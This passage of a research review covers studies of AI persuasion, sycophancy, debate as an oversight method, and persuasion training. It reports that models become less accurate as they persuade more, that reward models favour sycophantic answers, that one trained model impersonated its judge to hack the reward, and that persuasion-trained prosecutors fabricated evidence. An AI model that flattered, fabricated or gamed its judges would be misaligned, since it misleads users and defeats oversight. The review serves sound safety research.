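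Prompts that led to more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. In the April study, conversations contained an average of 21.8 claims under the information prompt and 4.3 under the basic one. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and 75% among developer-trained models. The researchers found the same pattern when they used participants' ratings of how much they had learned instead of claim counts.

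The density of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. In the April study, models told to show that other people agreed with the position made about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as under the basic prompt, but were slightly less persuasive.

The information prompt also reduced accuracy, and by very different amounts in different models. These are the April results, with the figure for all other prompts first and the figure for the information prompt second:

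| Model | Persuasive effect | Claims per conversation | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% |

Under the information prompt, a listener heard about 9 true claims from the older GPT-4o, 16 from GPT-4.5, 17 from the newer GPT-4o and 16 from Grok-3. These rough counts come from multiplying the number of claims by the share that were accurate. Over the same four models, the number of false claims rises from about 2 to 6, 11 and 19. Roughly five in six of the claims that the prompt added were accurate for the older GPT-4o, compared with fewer than three in ten for Grok-3.

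The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the experiments with several universities, offers an explanation that fits these counts in *How do AI models persuade?*. As a model makes more claims, it may run out of facts it has right and fall back on weaker material. AISI presents this only as a possibility for further research, and four models that differ in many other ways cannot establish it.

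The two versions of GPT-4o show how much a developer's training can matter. They are thought to be the same size, but OpenAI trained them differently after their initial training. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers estimate that a model would need more than a hundred times the computing power of the largest existing ones to gain as much persuasiveness from size alone. OpenAI has not published the details of this later training, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rewarded something like persuasiveness or produced longer, more detailed answers for another reason.

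Size had a different effect from training. Among open models given the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in computing power went with 1.8 more points of persuasion and 5 more percentage points of accurate claims. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinion by 1.2 points with claims that were 40% accurate. The largest, with 405 billion, moved it by 8.7 points with claims that were 74% accurate. These joint gains are evidence against an inherent conflict between truth and persuasion. Among developer-trained models, however, size did not reliably predict either quality.

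Finally, the researchers estimated what someone could achieve by using every method together. They trained a statistical model to predict persuasiveness from the choice of AI model, prompt, training and personalisation, and used it to find the 500 conversations that should have been the most persuasive. They then looked at what had happened in these conversations:

| | Average | Most persuasive settings |
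|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

In the most persuasive conversations, the share of inaccurate claims nearly doubles, but their number per conversation rises much more, from about one to nearly seven. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about five to sixteen.

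### Did the false claims do the persuading?

These results have two possible explanations. False claims may persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a model can make an invented figure as striking as it needs to be. Or models may persuade people by making many claims, and produce falsehoods as a by-product of making so many. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the second explanation, based on two tests.

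The March study compared Llama 3.1 405B when told to use fabricated information with the same model under the ordinary information prompt. Telling the model to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 percentage points but did not make it more persuasive. Its estimated persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower, though this could be chance.

The result counts against the idea that lying is enough to make a persuader more effective. However, the instruction hardly changed the model's behavior. Conversations under the information prompt contained about nine claims in that study, so an increase of 2.5 percentage points means one extra false claim every four or five conversations. We can't learn much from such a small difference about how well false claims persuade.

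In the other test, the researchers predicted the average opinion change in every experimental condition from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. If false claims persuaded better than true ones, conditions with more false claims should have changed opinions more than others with the same total. This did not happen in any of the studies. In the April study, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 more points of persuasion, but if the claim was inaccurate, the gain was 0.30 points smaller, so it was close to zero.

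The negative figure may reflect differences between the models more than the effect of the claims. In the first study, the penalty for an inaccurate claim was 3.45 points, far too large to be the effect of a single sentence. That study included very small models that were both inaccurate and unpersuasive, so inaccuracy was partly a sign of a weak model. Grok-3 could have affected the April result in the same way, since it made the most false claims and persuaded less than GPT-4.5. Still, the test gives no sign that false claims are especially persuasive.

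### A rough price for truth

If false claims are a by-product, a model should be able to leave them out and lose little of its persuasive effect. In the most persuasive settings, 30% of the 22.5 claims per conversation were inaccurate, or about 6.8. At 0.30 points per claim, removing them would reduce the persuasive effect by about 2 points, from 15.9 to 13.9, which is still well above the average of 9.4.

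The 0.30 figure is not the causal effect of adding one claim, because the researchers randomly assigned prompts rather than individual claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence also changes an argument's tone, length and structure. The true loss of persuasion from removing false claims could be smaller than 2 points. If false claims add as little persuasion as the April regression implies, removing them would make almost no difference, and a model that replaced them with true ones might even become more persuasive. The loss could also be larger. For example, an argument for the city charge may depend on its invented hospital figure, and without that figure the traffic counts may convince nobody.

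The estimate also assumes that someone can identify the false claims and that the model's samples include a wholly accurate conversation, which may be rare. Experiments that instruct a persuader to tell the truth test more directly how much truthfulness reduces persuasiveness.

### Out-arguing the experts

If the number of claims matters so much, a model should have an advantage over any person, because it can write faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four later experiments, with 6,923 people to persuade. It compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people who had good reason to try hard, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

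The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, 4.1 less than the AI models in the same study. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Professional fundraisers did no better than the debaters.

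The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it match their pace and message length, waiting about 92 seconds before each reply and writing roughly 55 words per message instead of nearly 300. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated the slower AI much lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but its ratings for enjoyment and for making them feel understood fell only about half as much. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

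This is better evidence for information density than the comparison of prompts, because the researchers deliberately limited how much the model could write. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, since shorter and slower messages differ in other ways too. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell why more claims help. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener, or people may take quantity as a sign of a strong case. How much persuasiveness a model would lose by making only true claims depends on which explanation is right. A shorter list of true claims might be just as persuasive to a listener who needs one suitable argument, but it would be less persuasive to a listener impressed by quantity.

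The slowed-down AI also provides a check on the 2-point estimate. Going from 37 claims to 12 reduced persuasion by 4.2 points. If persuasion depends on the proportional change in claims, as in the 2026 analysis, cutting 30% of them would reduce it by about 1.3 points. The two estimates come from different models and topics but are similar in size.

The 2026 results on accuracy are less reassuring than the earlier ones. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, unlike in the April 2025 regression, where false claims seemed to have almost no persuasive effect. Neither analysis suggests that falsehoods persuade better than truths, but if they persuade equally well, maximising a system's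 persuasiveness would not discourage false claims.

Some of the AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less, but listeners could barely tell. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People were as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A reward model trained on such listeners' changes of opinion will therefore get almost no information about whether claims are true.

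## Experiments that pick the answer a judge finds most convincing

Reward models usually learn from ratings rather than from changes of opinion, and raters are looking for good answers, so truth should have some influence on the score. Researchers have measured this influence by using best-of-n selection to pick the answers a judge approves of most and checking whether the selected answers are true.

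### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with their false beliefs. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked what the assistant thought. The researchers compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a well-written false answer that agreed with the user. For the sun, the false answer was that NASA's cameras have filters that make it look white.

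Anthropic trained Claude 2 using a preference model, which is a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. This preference model scored the false answer above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

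The comparison was uneven because each false answer was the best of 4,096 drafts, while the corrections were not selected this way. The results show that a heavily selected false answer can beat an ordinary true one, but not how it would do against a true answer selected just as heavily.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how sycophancy changed with the strength of selection. They drew 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the preference model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. The results differed by type:

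- Feedback sycophancy, which means judging an argument more kindly when the user likes it, increased.
- Answer sycophancy, which means changing a factual answer to fit the user's guess, decreased.
- Mimicry sycophancy, which means repeating the user's mistake, such as discussing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's, decreased.

Selecting for approval therefore made the responses more truthful in two of the three cases, but mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Selection and training may not have the same effect, although the different starting model and prompts could also explain the difference.

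Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for the effect of selection. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not, and let U be the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-n then changes the rate of agreement by

n × covariance of A and Uⁿ⁻¹.

As n grows, Uⁿ⁻¹ shrinks towards zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the result depends increasingly on the very top answers. Suppose a model agrees with the user in 48% of the lower-scoring half of its answers, 10% of the next 49%, and 90% of the top 1%, which is 30% overall. Best-of-4 lowers the rate of agreement to 16%, but best-of-32 raises it to 32% and best-of-256 to 84%. Sycophancy that falls up to 32 draws therefore may not keep falling with more.

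### The same answers with a different score

A false winner could mean that the model produced no true answer or that the preference model scored a true one lower. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues rescored the same 32 answers with the same preference model, but first added a short exchange to the start of each conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The preference model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers. Since better answers were already in the pool, the original scoring was at least part of the problem.

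In a harder test, the researchers told the helpful-only model to be sycophantic and drew 4,096 answers to each misconception. They compared the preference model with an ideal selector that always picks a true answer if there is one. For the hardest misconceptions, the ideal selector still returned a false answer about 25% of the time, and the preference model returned one about 75% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the preference model chose a false answer even though a true one was available.

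If none of 4,096 sampled answers is true, the model probably produces a true answer less than once in 1,400 attempts. This severely limits what sampling can find, but true answers are this rare partly because the model was instructed to be sycophantic. The ideal selector also picks any true answer, even an unpersuasive one, so the test shows that true answers were available but not that persuasive true answers were.

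Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar result with open models. OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and a reward model called UltraRM picked the best of up to 32 comments. The more comments UltraRM chose from, the more its pick depended on the user's opinion. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from UltraRM's internal activity, and subtracted the classifier's output from the reward. With this new score and the same generator, choosing from more comments made the pick depend less on the user's opinion. UltraRM's internal activity therefore contained information about sycophancy that its original score did not penalise. Feedback on a poem is not true or false, so this experiment concerns bias more than accuracy.

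Some of the flaws in these scores may come from the ratings they are based on. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data, then used those features to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

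Agreement is often correct, though, so a preference for agreeable answers may simply reflect a preference for correct ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded whether the user's claim was valid, and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery, and suggest that developers can get a score that better reflects truthfulness by changing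 who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

### Giving the judge an opponent

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", which can also help a judge who does not know the answer. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, which gives each a reason to attack the other's answer, and a weaker judge decides between them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested a version of this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater had to defend one of two answers, only one of which was right. A tool marked their quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who defends an assigned answer that is wrong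 half the time. Both formats had three rounds and a total limit of 900 words.

The researchers made the advocates more persuasive in two ways. With best-of-16 selection, the advocate wrote 16 versions of each argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to convince the judge. With critique and refinement, another model wrote several criticisms of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful, and the advocate rewrote the argument. Best-of-16 selection worked better. Increasing the number of versions from 16 to 32 did not help further, possibly because the researchers had also made the sampling more random.

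These are the judges' rates of correct answers when the advocates used best-of-16:

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often it won. Each pair of debaters swapped answers so that neither benefited from an easier side. Among 20 debaters that differed in model and amount of selection, the more persuasive ones led the model judge to the right answer more often, whereas more persuasive consultants led it to the wrong answer more often.

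The arithmetic of the two formats explains how the same kind of selection can have opposite effects. Let c be the chance that a consultant convinces the judge when defending the right answer, and w the chance when defending the wrong one. The judge's accuracy is

½ × (c + 1 − w),

so it falls whenever selection raises w more than c. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened because their models had already learned to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, which left more room for improvement on the wrong side. If a consultant became persuasive enough to win every time, accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

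In a debate between two copies of a model, both sides get the same selection. The researchers gave debaters Elo ratings, as in chess, with separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. The chance that the right answer wins is then

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_wrong − E_right)/400)).

If both sides become more persuasive by the same amount, the judge's accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy depends only on the lead held by the side arguing for the correct answer. A 100-point lead gives 64% accuracy, and a 200-point lead gives 76%. In the tournament, this lead grew as debaters became more persuasive overall.

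Having an opponent offsets a debater's gains in persuasiveness, but that alone doesn't explain why the side defending the correct answer gains more. Checkable evidence seems to have been essential. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations and left only arguments, and rose when they left only quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct. Belief may help too, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue better for positions that match their beliefs.

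Verifying quotations did not protect judges in consultancy, because an adviser can defend a wrong answer by quoting genuine passages and leaving out the rest, a practice called paltering. Human judges in consultancy most often erred because they failed to draw out the key quotations. In debate, they usually erred because the debater defending the right answer argued weakly and chose quotations poorly.

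There are two objections to using consultancy as the baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge was far too easy to exploit, as it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half of the consultants are wrong, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, so the decline in accuracy as persuasiveness rises may partly reflect a gullible judge. The other objection, made in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), is that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for consultancy, because what matters for training is whether an adviser scores better by arguing for the truth. An adviser who convinces the judge 80% of the time when right and 60% when wrong has a reason to prefer the truth, even though the judge usually accepts the wrong answer too.

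### From selected arguments to trained debaters

After Khan and colleagues published their results, a commenter objected that selecting answers at inference time is weak compared with training a debater directly against the judge, so the findings might not extend far. The researchers replied that best-of-n selection reasonably approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but agreed that actual training would apply much more optimization pressure and produce a wider range of persuasiveness.

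In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to debate copies of themselves, using a method that learns from preferred and rejected arguments. The task was again reading comprehension, with the story hidden from the judge. Training the debaters this way made the judge more accurate. They also trained a better-calibrated judge, and Michael reports that debate was still the only format in which stronger advocates significantly improved accuracy.

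In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to study how debate training might affect answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. After reading the exchange, a weaker model estimated how likely each solution was to be right. The simplest version of the method picked the solution with the highest estimate. The adversarial version picked the solution that held up best against the most damaging critiques.

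On programming problems, picking the answer the judge found most convincing lowered accuracy when there was no critique. Adding a critique removed this effect, even when the critique was sampled without selection. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques brought no clear further benefit. On visual puzzles, selection without a critique raised accuracy by about 20 points. The main results come from only 28 problems, and Arcadia Alignment notes that selection within one problem cannot reveal tricks that a trained model would learn to use across all problems.

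In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. When the model had no opponent, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them.

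In the debate version, a critic argued that each solution was wrong, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solution did not get. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training with the correct answers. Accuracy then held steady instead of collapsing, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

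An opponent can exploit the judge too. When critiques had no length limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by being long-winded, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. The critic also learned to attack every solution, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It made slow progress, although the same model could learn to identify correct solutions when it gave the verdict itself, which suggests that the main difficulty was convincing the judge.

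### When the false side wins

Debate works less well when the judge can see everything the debaters can. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that debate beat consultancy when advocates were assigned an answer to defend, but consistently beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, though less than in earlier studies.

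*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate works in some cases and fails in others. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's labelling by about 14 to 16 points for three of five combinations of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where it failed, the judge tended to summarise what the critic had claimed and did less checking of its own. This explanation is promising but not established, because the study tested only five combinations.

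Judges are especially likely to choose a false answer when it is argued for more forcefully than the true one. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one model give a factual answer and another vigorously defend a false one, with the same kind of model as judge. Even small models could persuade the judge to choose the false answer, often with high confidence. But the model giving the factual answer was not told to argue equally hard, so the result is better evidence for the effect of unequal effort than for a natural advantage of falsehood.

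In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the judges had no hidden text to rely on. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that the benefit depends on what the judge does with the arguments. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had already reported that debate worked better than consultancy across five kinds of judge.

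Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven model judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for judges in an incorrect minority. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with correct minorities giving up their answer 11.1% of the time and incorrect minorities 27.8%. The false side's advantage in the first case therefore seems to have come from the make-up of the panel.

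### Telling a poor pool from a poor judge

To separate the effect of the pool of answers from the effect of the judging, an experiment has to keep the pool fixed and include someone who knows which answers are true. Sharma and colleagues' test with 4,096 answers meets both conditions. On the hardest misconceptions, the pool had no true answer in a quarter of cases, and the score missed a true answer in half. Arcadia Alignment's experiment also meets both conditions, because the researchers could check every solution. When a critique raises accuracy there without changing the solutions, the improvement must come from better judging.

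Without an ideal selector, changing the score is conclusive only if the new score finds better answers. It did for Papadatos and Freedman, which shows that the old score was at fault. When the new score doesn't find better answers, the pool may not contain any, or both scores may be bad.

The head-to-head comparisons of prepared answers provide no evidence about the pool, because the researchers supplied both answers. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a judge can reach the wrong verdict because the debater with the right answer never made a convincing argument or because the judge ignored one, and the accuracy figure does not distinguish the two. Their reading of the transcripts suggests that the debaters were mostly responsible. A direct test would replace the weak arguments with better ones, perhaps written by a skilled human, and show them to the same judge.

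Training makes the separation harder because it changes the pool of answers. Kenton and colleagues partly got around this by training the same model with correct answers in place of the judge. That run's peak accuracy was 4.7 points higher than that of the run with a judge and no critic. The judge accounts for the difference, since the model could evidently learn to do better.

None of these designs measures how much persuasiveness is lost by requiring the answer to be true, which is the gap in score between the highest-scoring answer in the pool and the highest-scoring true one. Sharma and colleagues could have calculated this gap, because they had scored and checked all 4,096 answers to each misconception. Their main results instead count how often the winner was false, which treats a true answer that lost narrowly the same as one that scored far lower.

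## Experiments that train models to persuade

Marks's toy model predicts that training for persuasiveness can remove all truth from a model's outputs. The 77,000-person study hardly tests this prediction, because training its Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations barely made them more persuasive. Other researchers have rewarded models directly for persuading an audience, and some have then tried to reverse the resulting loss of truthfulness.

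### Imitating the more popular of two messages

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each read two messages about the same subject and wrote down some thoughts before choosing one of the messages.

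The simpler training method was rejection fine-tuning. For each of 1,024 subjects, the model wrote two messages, and the researchers kept the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. They then trained the model to imitate the selected messages and reasoning in a single pass through the data. In effect, this builds best-of-2 selection into the model's weights. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages.

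GPT-4o then checked messages about another 1,024 subjects for claims that misrepresented the source. In the table, the win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate, imitation | Win rate, text feedback | False before training | False, imitation | False, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
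| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six rows, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone" when the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the reported figure was 78.

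Some of these increases are large only in relative terms. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose 57%, but only from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, which could be chance, and its win rate barely changed. The paper's summary also pairs some gains with harms from different runs. It lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama's sales gain came from imitation and its rise in deception came from text feedback. Qwen's social media posts are the clearest case of a trade-off, since the share of false ones more than doubled under both methods. Llama's posts are an exception, because they became more popular and more accurate even though accuracy was not part of the reward.

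The results also show that training a model to imitate selected messages has different effects from selecting them. If the audience ranked messages consistently, a perfect imitator of best-of-2 would beat the untrained model two-thirds of the time. Its share of false messages could at most double, because a false message can win only if at least one of the two is false. With imitation alone, Qwen's social media model won just 55% of its contests, but its share of false posts rose by a factor of 2.4. The excess over doubling is only about seven posts and may be chance. Still, the model achieved only a third of the possible gain in popularity, while its share of false posts rose at least as much as selection could have raised it.

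People preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), much as the simulated audience had.

### A prosecutor rewarded for convincing the juror

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior much more than one round of imitation can. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, researchers from Microsoft and Princeton trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases came with a numbered list of evidence, so the researchers could check a prosecutor's statements against a complete record.

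A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each of three speeches. The reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The juror was either neutral, starting at 50%, or stubborn, starting at 10% with instructions to demand overwhelming proof.

Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. A claim counted as fabricated if it introduced a specific, checkable detail, such as a named witness, a document or a date, that was not in the evidence. In one theft trial, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that did not exist and "a public-house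 surveillance video".

The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest about what it presented, but the model still fabricated, and did so more often when the juror was harder to convince. By the end of training, nearly every case presented to the stubborn juror contained some fabrication, compared with 73% of cases presented to the neutral one. Fabrication also carried over to tasks outside the training data, in which the models persuaded a buyer to view a house or advised a patient on nutrition.

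The researchers looked for 42 persuasion strategies in 8,800 simulated trials to find out what the reward favoured. They classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned, and adjusted for differences between cases, prompts and models. Distorting the evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final probability of guilt. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgements) were also associated with it. Training could therefore favour whichever effective strategies the model found most easily.

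These are correlations, and they differ from the results of the 77,000-person study, where false claims had no advantage over true ones. The juror's instructions may explain some of the difference. The juror was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". This makes the juror much like the naive judge in the courtroom game. If the juror had reasoned like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, its belief could not have risen from 10% to 96% on average.

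Simulated listeners may also overvalue invented evidence for other reasons. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, every model tested agreed only slightly with the record of what had changed people's minds. The models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and an invented document is one such sign. Other persuasion training has the same weakness. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), for example, a Qwen3-4B persuader learns from a listener and a judge that are both copies of Qwen3-14B.

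### Deception or hallucination?

A prosecutor that fabricates a claim may know that the claim has no support, which the researchers call deception, or may have lost track of the evidence, which they call hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the model at each of these stages whether the claims were true. One version of the question showed only the case and the evidence. The other returned the model to the point in the trial just before it made the claim and had the judge interrupt to demand a truthful answer.

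Both explanations applied. The models recognised some of their inventions as false and accepted others as true. A model at any given stage recognised later inventions more easily, so fabrication had become more blatant. But later versions of the model accepted more of any given set of inventions as true. The models also made more mistakes when they were back in the role of prosecutor.

A model may recognise a falsehood when questioned without having considered it while writing, so the test cannot establish how much of the fabrication was deliberate. Whether it was deliberate matters less under the definition of an AI lie that Evans and colleagues proposed, because training had strongly selected these claims for their effect on the juror and hardly at all for their truth, whatever the model believed.

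The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. If models fabricate because they cannot recognise unsupported claims, teaching them to recognise such claims should help. The researchers therefore added a second training objective, in which the models labelled statements as true or false. To keep the models from relying on length or style, they included real evidence with one detail changed and real evidence in different words. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many misaligned strategies as before, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause.

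### Training the cost away

The researchers next tried a longer prompt that defined all 42 strategies and banned the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this prompt reduced the number of misaligned strategies per case by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger one.

Some models also learned from clean demonstrations, transcripts without any misaligned strategies. There were two sets of 614 transcripts, one from the model itself and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations brought the reduction to 45% for the smaller model and 16% for the larger. Adding the models' own demonstrations brought it to 19% and 27%, respectively.

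These improvements faded once training rewarded the models only for changing the juror's belief. The models soon returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In some cases, a model correctly listed the banned strategies in its written reasoning and then used them in its speech.

Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that an automated auditor found in a case. Since the stubborn juror's probability could rise by at most 0.9, using three such strategies would cancel even the largest possible gain. These are the results after 200 steps with the penalty and the longer prompt:

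| Starting point | Misaligned strategies, 4B | Misaligned strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

Both groups became more persuasive and better behaved after training. With GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, the small models balanced the two qualities about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-14B and when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror.

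The penalty reduced coercion, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than it reduced false or distorted claims. Its design may be partly responsible, because it applied only once per strategy. A prosecutor that had already fabricated one claim could fabricate more without further penalty.

The same model played the juror, applied the penalty and measured the final results, so the prosecutors could have learned to write fabrications that it missed. Doctoral students checked its verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them. This is reassuring, but the sample was small, and the penalised models it included were only halfway through training.

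The penalty also does not apply to most paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. A prosecutor may still withhold evidence that favours the defendant, and the list of acceptable strategies includes selective framing and appeals to what the juror already believes.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures deception by how far the listener's beliefs are from the facts, rather than by the speaker's strategies. A speaker who misleads by leaving something out therefore also scores badly. This measure matched people's judgements of deception better than the alternatives tested. Models trained with it through reinforcement learning were 77.6% less deceptive than other models trained to follow instructions.

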